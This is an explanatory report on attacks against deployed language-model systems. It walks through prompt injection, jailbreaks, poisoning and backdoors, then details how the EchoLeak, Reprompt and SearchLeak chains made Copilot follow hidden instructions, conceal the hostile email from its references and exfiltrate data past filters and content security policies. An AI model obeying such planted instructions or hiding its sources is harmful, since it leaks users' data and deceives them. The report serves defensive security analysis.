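# How adversarial attacks combine in deployed large language model systems

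## What a deployed language model system contains and how it can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It can answer a question, but by itself it cannot open a file or send a message. Workplace assistants and coding tools can do these things because developers have connected a model to software that searches documents, stores earlier conversations, runs programs and sends email. An LLM system includes both the model and everything connected to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts prompts, retrieval components, memory stores, tool interfaces, monitoring and human operators among its parts. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) adds that such a system inherits the weaknesses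 of ordinary software and gains new ones from the model and its connections.

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system act against the wishes of the people who run or use it. The harm depends heavily on the system around the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in a system that can write to a database. Many attacks on deployed systems combine several weaknesses, some of which would hardly be worth reporting alone.

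### One request, step by step

An employee might ask her company's assistant which suppliers are late with deliveries and tell it to email the list to her manager.

Her question first goes to the orchestrator, ordinary software that places it below the system prompt, which contains standing instructions the developer wrote in advance in plain language. So far, all the text comes from her and the developer, and the company has reason to trust both.

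The orchestrator then searches for material that might help with the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component compares the question with an index of documents and selects the closest passages. If the index holds only signed contracts, a few staff members can write to it, but if it holds the employee's inbox, anyone who knows her address can. The orchestrator may also add notes from a memory store, which the system compiled from earlier conversations and any outside text they contained.

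All of this ends up in the context window, the text that the model processes at once. The window contains the developer's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email, one after another, and the model generates a continuation of the whole. The company that trained the model also shaped its behaviour, as did an unknown number of strangers who wrote the training text scraped from the public web.

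Suppose the continuation is a request to look up delivery dates in the purchasing database. This is a tool call. The model produces a function name and its input values, ordinary software carries out the call, often with the employee's own permissions, and the result goes back into the context window. A system that repeats this cycle over several steps is an agent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that hostile text entering the cycle at any point can steer later actions. Such text can enter through a tool's description, which the tool's maker writes and the model uses to work out what the tool is for, or through the tool's results, which can include text written by anyone whose content the tool fetches.

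Before the answer reaches the screen, it may be checked by a guardrail, a separate filter or model that the operator controls and that blocks unsafe inputs or outputs. The employee's browser then displays the answer. To show an image, the browser contacts the server named in the image's address, and doing so can send private data out of the company, a leak known as exfiltration. Even the employee's short request crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

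### The main kinds of attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse or that its operator's policy prohibits. NIST gives two reasons why jailbreaks work. First, models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can exploit the conflict between these aims. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model can interpret a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

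Prompt injection means getting a model or application to treat attacker-controlled content as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives through outside content such as a web page, a document or a tool result, and the user is usually the victim. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in a CV telling it to approve the application, and the system complies. One doctored page can also affect every user whose application retrieves it, as Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain*.

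Poisoning means planting false or malicious material in training data, a retrieval store, a memory or a tool description. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoned training data can leave a backdoor in the model, a word or phrase that changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears. The attacker may need to poison only a small part of the dataset to create one.

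In data extraction, the attacker tries to obtain information from the system. This may be text that the model memorised in training, the system prompt, or documents that the retrieval component has placed in the context window. NIST cites an experiment in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. The appropriate defence depends heavily on where the data is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that fixing memorisation does not stop a search index from returning documents to people who should not see them.

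In a supply-chain compromise, someone tampers with a model file, software package or plug-in before the operator installs it, and the operator unknowingly builds on it. Retraining does not reliably repair a tampered model. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. Suppliers' products can also fail without an attack. Moia and colleagues note that a fault in open-source software that ChatGPT relied on exposed users' names and payment details.

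Resource exhaustion attacks make the system slow, unavailable or prohibitively expensive to run. An attacker can flood the system with requests. NIST describes a subtler method, in which a short injected instruction tells the model to complete a long task before answering. Operators often pay for models by use, so these attacks can also raise their bills.

Practitioners rate some of these dangers above others. OWASP (2026), a non-profit project that publishes ranked lists of software risks, used thousands of real incidents to compile its latest list for LLM applications. Prompt injection came first and resource exhaustion sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP had relatively few recorded cases of prompt injection, so its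 first place depends a good deal on expert judgement about what could happen. There might be few records because attacks are rare or because nobody recognised them, and the ranking does not show which.

### Where jailbreaking ends and prompt injection begins

Moia and colleagues note that researchers often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", has also complained about this (Willison, 2024). *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his strict test for telling them apart. By his test, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application. An attack counts as prompt injection only if it works because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

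Others relate jailbreaking to prompt injection differently. The *LLM01* entry in an earlier edition of the OWASP list gave jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticised an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for classifying jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy places both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under "direct prompting attack", a broader heading for everything a hostile user might type. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or a goal of it. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into seven stages and treat the two as successive steps, in which injection gets the attacker's text into the context window and jailbreaking then overcomes any refusal.

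The second step of that last scheme is often unnecessary. If the injected text asks for something the model would ordinarily do, such as forwarding an email, there is no refusal to overcome, and a model that is very hard to jailbreak gives its operator little protection against this attack. The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections therefore matters in practice. It seems best to use "jailbreak" for defeating a refusal and "prompt injection" for giving someone's text an authority that its author does not have, even though one message can do both.

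### One channel for instructions and data

A model can act on a sentence in a CV because, according to NIST, an LLM does not receive data and instructions in separate channels. Everything in the context window reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words in which it processes text. Developers insert tags that mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these sources different degrees of authority. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and no separate mechanism enforces them, so the model has to learn to follow them.

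Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well this learning had worked. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The average probability the probes gave that this part was the model's reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was wrapped in tags that marked it as the user's words.

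The style of the text determined how the model represented its source, and the tag made almost no difference. These figures come from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in others. In their 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed the least confusion about the source to 70% where they showed the most. A defender would want the model to rely on the tags because only the provider controls them, whereas an attacker can control the style of a web page.

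Willison (2022) had described the problem much earlier, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The post discussed a demonstration by Riley Goodside in which a model told to translate a text stopped translating because the text contained a command. Willison named the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an attack on the language that programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input directly into an SQL command, a malicious visitor can supply input that closes the data and begins a new command. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command.

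Willison hoped for something similar in language models, a request with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already had two such slots and that injection through the data slot still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) to having no idea how to stop the attack reliably. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the original post saying that the two-slot solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on existing architectures.

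David C's article for the NCSC goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data by different processes, so a programmer can enforce the separation between them. An LLM has no such separation to enforce, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, marking stretches of text as data and scanning for attacks all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. A security team that expects an equivalent of the parameterised query will therefore connect the model to sensitive tools while waiting for a fix that may never come. Even though a fix was available for SQL injection, David C says it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made such attacks rare.

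David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own or its user's authority on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but if an LLM is inherently confusable, system designers should assume that the trick will sometimes succeed and estimate the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

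Brodt and colleagues also object to the comparison because it understates the damage. SQL injection mostly harms the database, whereas prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to access. These objections don't quite refute NIST, which still describes the mixing of data and instructions as a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. The comparison holds for the cause but not for the remedy. David C's claim that there will be no complete remedy is a reasonable forecast about models of the present design, but nobody has shown that a different design could not do better.

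### Compound vulnerabilities and the people who exploit them

If a model can be confused, the consequences depend on what else is in the system. A compound vulnerability is a weakness that arises when several flaws or features work together, though each alone may be minor. For example, an online bookshop's assistant might read customers' emails, look up any order, and send replies without staff review. Each feature is useful, and a developer who inspected them separately would have no obvious reason to object to any of them. Together, however, they let a stranger send an email containing text that the assistant treats as an instruction, and receive another customer's home address in the reply. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own orders would prevent this leak. A member of staff who reads each reply before it goes out might also catch it.

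EchoLeak, in which a single email passed four safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case of this kind. A compound vulnerability need not involve hostile instructions. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) discuss an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search component uses to represent the meaning of a text. An eavesdropper who intercepts them can reconstruct personal information. The user sees only a web page, but Singh and colleagues trace the failure to the page's interaction with the embedding model, the database that stores the embeddings, the retrieval interface and the application's logic. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch a longer chain, in which a poisoned document in a retrieval store carries an indirect prompt injection disguised with unusual characters, and the model then reveals its system prompt and calls a tool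 that has more permissions than it needs. Because attacks can combine in this way, they do not treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive categories.

An attacker's contribution to such a chain depends on their position relative to the system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list seven attacker models, meaning sets of assumptions about what an attacker can reach and know, and four positions cover most cases. An ordinary user can type prompts and observe the answers, which is enough to attempt jailbreaks, extract prompts or run up costs. A writer of outside content may never use the system, but can write a page, email or support ticket that it later processes. A supplier can alter a model, dataset, package or tool before the operator receives it. An insider already has access to logs, prompts, stored data or settings, and may not need to deceive the model.

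One person can occupy several of these positions, one after another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, then poisons a public web page, waits for the system to retrieve it, and uses the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from those who can inspect the model's internal parameters to those who see only its replies. An attacker who knows which defence is in place can design an attack to get around it, and such an adaptive attack is a much harder test of the defence than a fixed list of known attacks.

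### Attack success rates and how they combine

Researchers usually report test results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions. The figure means little without the goal and the conditions. Ye and colleagues, for instance, told agents to summarise a web page on a machine that also held a file of secrets. They ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary injected commands succeeded 0–2% of the time against all the models but one, and 26% against that one. With the same models, task and definition of success, the rate rose to 56–70% when the text also imitated a more trusted source.

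A low ASR reflects only the attacks that testers tried. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human testers routinely reached an ASR of 100% against models with almost perfect scores on safety benchmarks. Small samples also call for some caution, because if the true rate were 3%, about one in twenty runs of 100 attempts would produce no successes.

When an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, its probability of success is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose a hostile email has a 50% chance of being retrieved, the model then follows its instruction 20% of the time, and the output filter then misses the result 30% of the time. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. Adding steps that can fail lowers this probability, which is the reason for placing several safeguards in a row.

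The other rule applies when the attacker has alternative routes and needs only one of them. If the routes work with probabilities *a* and *b*, both fail with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With a 10% chance through email and a 20% chance through a shared document, the attacker's overall chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. The same rule applies to repeated attempts, so an attack that works 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

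Both calculations assume independence, meaning that knowing the outcome of one step or route doesn't change the probability that another succeeds. Real attacks often break this assumption. NIST warns that models that screen for harmful text may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor. This is plausible because wording that misleads one language model may well mislead another.

Suppose half of all hostile messages are skilfully written and get past either of two safeguards 90% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and get past either one only 10% of the time. Each safeguard, tested alone, misses 50% of attacks. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each half, 41% of attacks get past both (the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1), rather than the 25% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates. To get the right answer by multiplying, a tester would have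 to measure the second safeguard only on the messages that had already passed the first.

For alternative routes, the formula errs in the opposite direction and overestimates the attacker's chance of success. If the same messages were sent by two routes, each guarded by one of these safeguards, the formula would give a 75% chance that at least one route works. The true figure would be 59%, because the clumsy messages tend to fail on both routes. Likewise, sending 100 copies of an email that the model reliably ignores does not give the attacker 100 separate chances.

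## How one email passed four safeguards in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses RAG to answer employees' questions from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, discovered that a stranger could get some of that material by sending one email. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

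Aim reported the problem privately, and Microsoft took five months to fix it. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft completed the repair that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on June 11. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the official record, lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders can hardly check this, but Microsoft is well placed to know because the stolen data would have passed through one of its own services.

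The same record contains two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessors considered the attack easy and said it required no account or user action. They disagreed mainly about whether the damage spread beyond the component that contained the flaw. That is hard to judge for EchoLeak, which involved a mailbox, a language model, a chat page, a browser and a Teams service.

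### What the attacker could and could not do

The attacker could email an employee from any address. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, the attacker had no account at the company and no help from an insider. The attacker also could not question Copilot or see its answers, so they needed a way to get instructions to it and a way to get data out. The email contained only text, so a malware scanner had nothing to detect.

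The attacker did need to know how Copilot worked. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering it, which makes EchoLeak an adaptive attack.

The researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, explains that she did first have to ask Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email. Goldman's article might suggest that the email only had to arrive, because it says that Copilot scans emails in the background.

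The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many everyday office topics and repeated the hostile instructions under each. Search components usually divide long documents into chunks and index each separately, so this email could match many questions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

### The chain, one safeguard at a time

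The first safeguard was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reached Copilot's language model. It could work only if hostile instructions looked different from ordinary mail. Aim's researchers phrased their instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Office workers constantly email each other to ask for information, so a classifier strict enough to block this message would presumably have blocked many legitimate emails too. Ravia adds that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, which makes such classifiers difficult to train.

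If the chain had stopped there, the attacker would have had some influence over Copilot's answers and might have tried to mislead the employee, for instance with false bank details for a supplier. But they would have had no way to get any data back, so her files would have stayed inside the company.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so the researchers had it put a link in its answer, with the stolen information written into the link's address. Anyone who follows a link sends its full address to the server, where the server's owner can read it. As a second safeguard, Copilot removed links to outside sites before the employee saw the answer. This worked only if the filter recognised everything that the chat page would turn into a link. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which has more than one way of writing links. The filter caught the common form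 but missed one in which the address is written separately from the words that the reader clicks. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, concludes that Microsoft forgot about this form.

At this stage the attack would have been one-click, meaning the data would have left the company only if the employee clicked a link in an answer from her company's own assistant.

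The third safeguard relied on her having to click a link before any data could leave. Images need no click, because a browser fetches them automatically when it displays the page. Markdown writes images in much the same way as links, and the filter had the same gap for both. The researchers therefore had Copilot produce an image with the secret in its address. But the browser refused to fetch the image, so at this stage they still had only the link.

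The browser refused because of the fourth safeguard, a content security policy, which is a website's list of the domains from which the browser may load content. Copilot's list named about thirty domains, most of them Microsoft's, and the attacker's was not among them. Such a list prevents leaks only if the allowed domains don't pass requests on, but some of Microsoft's services fetch material from other addresses on request. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites. It would pass the secret on to the attacker's server only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, so this route would again have required a careless employee.

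Then they found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then requested it from the attacker's server, with the secret in the address. Willison calls the Teams address an open redirect, which sends the browser on to another site. Ravia's account fits a relay better, since he says the browser would not follow redirects when loading an image. With a relay, Microsoft's server makes the last request, so the browser's policy does not apply to it.

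Ravia also counts four safeguards, but he omits the click and includes the references Copilot gives for its answers. The email asked its reader not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the references. The theft would have worked without this step, but the employee would have had a better chance of tracing it.

### Flaws and features

The gap in the link filter was a programming mistake, but most of the rest of the chain was features working as designed. Employees use Copilot partly to find out what outsiders have written to them, so the search component correctly returned an email that matched the question. Browsers load images automatically on almost every web page. The classifier did fail to catch the email, but any detector that has to judge by wording can be expected to miss some attacks. The model followed the email because it receives instructions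 and data through the same channel.

The Teams service is harder to classify. Reddy and Gujral treat it as a case of server-side request forgery, a well-known flaw in which an outsider gets a server to fetch an address of the outsider's choosing. But a service that previews web pages has to fetch them, and in Teams the person who supplies the address usually wants to see the page. The service became a way to get data out of the company when Copilot's chat page could send it an address that an outsider had caused the model to write.

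This mixture may help explain why the fix took five months. Gruss told Goldman that this was very long for such a fix, and that part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the vulnerability to them. A team that examined only the Teams service might reasonably have found nothing to fix.

Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates would badly underestimate the danger. The link filter missed the second notation every time, and the relay passed on any request of the right form. A classifier that lets a particular email through once will probably do so again. After the researchers had found the gaps, the main uncertainties were whether Copilot would retrieve the email and whether the model would follow its instructions. The researchers needed months of preparation to get past the safeguards, which then did little to stop the finished attack.

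### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that a system is at risk of this kind of theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, the model follows them and collects the private data, and the external channel sends the data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to give the model instructions or no way to get the data out.

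Copilot clearly had the first two elements. It could read whatever the employee could read, and anyone could write to her inbox. The third is less obvious. A list of Copilot's tools would have shown no way to contact an outsider, and Microsoft had added two controls to keep data in. The data left through the software that displayed the answer. Willison's definition covers this, because it counts loading an image or offering a link as external communication. But a developer who applied the test only to the assistant's advertised abilities would have found two of the three elements and concluded that the system was safe. The trifecta explains EchoLeak well, but using it to predict the attack would have required tracing everything that could happen to the model's output, including what Teams did with an image request.

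The test also applies only to data theft. An attacker who wants to give the employee false bank details doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out.

Ravia prefers another description, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which instructions from an untrusted source direct a model to trusted data elsewhere in its context window. He compares it to "stack overflow", a term that helped engineers develop a defence against one particular type of memory error. Willison doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term, since it has the same cause as every other prompt injection. He is right about the cause, but Ravia's description is still useful in practice because it suggests something to check besides the wording of an email. A safeguard might look for cases in which a message from outside the company determines what Copilot does with documents from inside it.

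### What the proposed fixes would cost

Reddy and Gujral propose a long list of defences and match them to the steps of the attack in a table. They mention "our tests" but state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table shows what they expect each defence to do.

Their mildest proposal is to put tags around text from outside and tell the model not to obey anything between them. This barely reduces the system's usefulness, but it may not help much, given what Ye and colleagues found about tags. Microsoft (2025) uses a more elaborate version called spotlighting, which can insert a marker throughout the outside text or convert all of it into a different encoding. Microsoft describes it as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

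A stricter proposal would separate outside email from internal documents. Copilot would answer from internal sources unless the employee explicitly asked it to include outside ones. Reddy and Gujral say that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They acknowledge that the separation could make Copilot miss relevant information. The loss could be serious, because an employee who wants to know which suppliers are late may need both the purchasing database and the suppliers' emails. If she has to request outside email every time, she will probably do so routinely, and Copilot will retrieve the attacker's message with the rest. Perhaps for this reason, the table marks this defence as unable to stop zero-click theft, despite the claim in the text.

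Reddy and Gujral would also remove untrusted web addresses from incoming email before the model reads it. Had Copilot done this, the model would have had no address to send the data to, unless the attacker had found a way to disguise one. But employees could then no longer ask Copilot for a link that a supplier had sent them. They also recommend searching for phrases typical of prompt injection, but this would probably have failed for the same reason Microsoft's classifier did.

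Controls on the output seem a better trade-off. Copilot could display only a small, safe subset of Markdown and refuse links and images from unapproved domains. Losing outside images would matter little for an assistant that mainly answers questions about a company's own documents. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict list of allowed domains to stop both the automatic image and the relay. But they would keep the company's own domains on the list, and the relay in EchoLeak was on one of Microsoft's own domains. Their proposed signed image proxy looks stronger because it would fetch only addresses that trusted software had cryptographically signed, and neither the model nor the attacker could forge the signature. Someone would have to build and maintain the proxy, and unsigned images would not appear.

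Finally, Copilot could ask the employee before contacting an outside server. Microsoft already relies on approval in Outlook, where Copilot drafts a message but the user has to send it, and admits that this makes the product less convenient. The table lists human approval as stopping nearly every step of EchoLeak, which probably overstates its effect. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses an experiment published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that periodically asked for their permission. One request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic used the result to promote an automatic alternative, and an office assistant might ask less often than a coding agent. Still, so few testers refused the command that human approval should not be the only safeguard protecting a company's files from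 outsiders.

Willison argues that the way out is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making a system much less useful, and the trade-offs above support this. Microsoft similarly does not count on blocking every injection, and tries to ensure that a successful one does no harm. It prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an earlier leak through Markdown images, Microsoft blocked the technique deterministically, and it says that it also looks for variants of every problem reported to it. However, a deterministic defence is guaranteed to stop only the attacks its rules cover. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed was also deterministic, but its rules did not cover the notation the attack used.

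### Reprompt and SearchLeak

In 2026 the security company Varonis published two more attack chains that stole data through Copilot. Microsoft has since fixed both. *Reprompt* concerns Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker put a prompt in the address of a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, and Copilot executed it when the page opened, as though the user had typed it. This feature helps people share or automate questions, but it also allowed a stranger to ask questions in the victim's name.

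Copilot had a safeguard against putting private information into the web addresses it fetched, but it applied only to the first request, so a repeated request went through unchecked. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what it had just received, and the exchange continued even if the victim closed the chat. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what the attacker would ask for later. Varonis stresses that, unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt did not need the victim to type a prompt. However, it did need her to click a link, which EchoLeak did not. According to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*, there were no reports that anyone had exploited Reprompt.

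SearchLeak was closer to EchoLeak. It affected the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which has access to a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack with three steps. As in Reprompt, the prompt was contained in a link to a genuine Microsoft page, which the victim had to click once. The prompt told Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and produce an image whose address contained what it found. Microsoft's software neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished writing its answer. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, had already requested the image. The content security policy allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetched the image from an address the attacker had chosen, and this sent the data to the attacker.

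Two steps of EchoLeak therefore recurred a year after the first fix. In both attacks, an automatically loaded image carried the data out of the chat page, and a Microsoft service on the list of allowed domains relayed it to the attacker. The output filter also failed both times, in 2025 because it did not recognise everything that the page would display and in 2026 because it acted too late. The 2026 attack did not use a retrieved email or the second Markdown notation.

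Bing's return is the most awkward of these for Microsoft, because Bing was on the list of allowed domains that Ravia published in June 2025. Checking every domain on that list for services that fetch addresses on request was an obvious precaution after EchoLeak. Either Microsoft did not do this or the check missed Bing's image search. Varonis now recommends such a review to security teams.

Varonis says that each link in SearchLeak was necessary, which is true of the attack as its researchers built it, but some links were easier to replace than others. If Microsoft had fixed only the handling of prompts in web addresses, an attacker might have sent the same instructions by email, as in EchoLeak. Closing the relay would have blocked both routes, at least until someone found another.

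Attackers have had other ways to get data out. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal, which the company reported in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed in August 2026. It also began with a prompt in a link, but it sent the data out through Copilot's ability to fetch web pages, as Reprompt had. Willison also describes a leak in Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so the data left when the user opened one. Trusted relays are not unique to Microsoft. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed its agent to contact only certain domains, but these included Anthropic's own, which researchers used to upload a victim's files to an attacker's account.

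Copilot may have had other recurrences that the public cannot see. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official entry for SearchLeak, has the same title as the entry for EchoLeak, and its one-sentence description mentions command injection but not the image or Bing. MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records another flaw under that title, from March 2026. Without an account from the discoverers, like those for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, readers cannot tell from such a title whether a flaw involved an old link.

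## What happens when several attack techniques are combined in one input

EchoLeak got past four safeguards in sequence, but its email also combined two techniques: a request worded like routine office mail and a supposed compliance reason for not mentioning the email. Unlike a chain, which exploits different weaknesses at different points in a system, a combined input puts several techniques into one text, so the same filter or model processes them together. The techniques may then reinforce or interfere with each other.

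### How often attackers combine techniques

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, gathered 20 public datasets of prompt injections and devised PIAtlas, which sorts the wording of injections into six classes by what the attacker changes. An attacker can rework the instruction itself, fake its source with formatting that looks like the system's own, or obscure it through encoding, misspelling or translation. They can also give a reason to comply, such as urgency or authority, place the request in a role or a fictional situation, or dictate the form of the answer, for instance by forbidding a refusal.

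An LLM labelled 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks in this way. Damianakis labelled a sample of 300 records separately, and the two sets of class labels agreed closely. The median benchmark template used two classes, and 77% of templates used one or two.

A typical template uses two classes, a command plus one other technique. This is less of a combination than it sounds, because every injection tells the model to do something, and so 99% of the templates carry the instruction class. The 77% share of templates that use one or two classes also depends heavily on one benchmark, which supplied 2,000 templates by combining five standard wrappers with 400 tool names. Almost none of those 2,000 use more than two classes, and without them the share falls to about 59%.

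Attacks on a live defence combine more techniques than benchmark attacks do. Damianakis and Psounis also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which contestants tried to get past the defences of a simulated email assistant and could retry after failing. Only 23% of these templates used one or two classes of technique. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of them, compared with 5% of the benchmark templates.

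Contestants chose to combine techniques after seeing feedback, but this does not show that combinations work better. The labels record which techniques an attack contains, not whether it succeeded, and only 1.4% of the distinct competition entries achieved their objective. The labelled sample also over-represents entries that got the assistant to send an email. Contestants may have found that extra techniques helped, or they may have kept adding them to attacks that still failed. Finding out which would require comparing combined attacks with each of their techniques used alone.

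### Two standards for a combination

A combination of two techniques should at least work more often than the stronger one alone. If one technique works 76% of the time and another 44%, an attacker who combines them and succeeds 70% of the time would have done better using only the first.

A more demanding standard treats the techniques as independent alternative routes to success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.76)(1 − 0.44), or about 87%. An attacker could expect the same rate from two separate messages, each using one technique. A combination that works 80% of the time therefore succeeds more often than the stronger technique alone, but this is not evidence that the techniques help each other. The combination may still be useful to an attacker who can send only one message, or who expects a failed first attempt to alert somebody.

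The figures of 76% and 44% come from *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026). Wang wrote 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten techniques, and ran them against a simulated assistant that was supposed to answer only questions about email. The tests used four defence settings. The first had no filter, and the second blocked a list of suspicious phrases. The third added checks for signs of role-play, encoding and changes of topic, and the fourth also checked for manipulative language and tasks unrelated to email.

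Under the strictest setting, obfuscation succeeded 76% of the time. Flattery and promises of reward succeeded 48% of the time, emotional appeals 44%, and giving the model a new persona 12%. Wang reports that, in the same setting, obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal worked 97.6% of the time. That is 21.6 points higher than obfuscation alone and 11 points higher than expected if the two techniques succeeded independently.

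However, Wang calculated the 97.6% rather than measuring it. The calculation uses the independence formula, then adds a bonus of 4 to 14 points for how well the two techniques are thought to complement each other. The 11-point excess over independence is that bonus. Because the bonus was assumed, it cannot be evidence that obfuscation and emotional appeals reinforce each other.

The bonuses also affect which pair ranks first. Without them, obfuscation with payload splitting (spreading an instruction over several fragments) would rank first among Wang's five leading pairs, at 88%, and obfuscation with an emotional appeal would rank third.

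Even the 87% may be the wrong prediction for a filter, because the formula assumes that one successful technique is enough. A filter inspects the whole message. If it blocks anything it recognises, a message in which both techniques remain visible gets through only when the filter recognises neither. With independent techniques, that happens 0.76 × 0.44 = 33% of the time. If the obfuscation also disguised the emotional wording, the rate might stay near 76%. Choosing between these figures requires testing combined messages on the filter.

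Wang measured the single-technique rates, but the measurements are limited. Wang counts an attack as successful if it passes the filter, whether or not a model would then obey it, so every technique scores 100% when there is no filter. Wang also acknowledges that the assistant was a set of rules rather than a working language model. An obfuscated instruction might easily pass the filter but be unintelligible to the model behind it.

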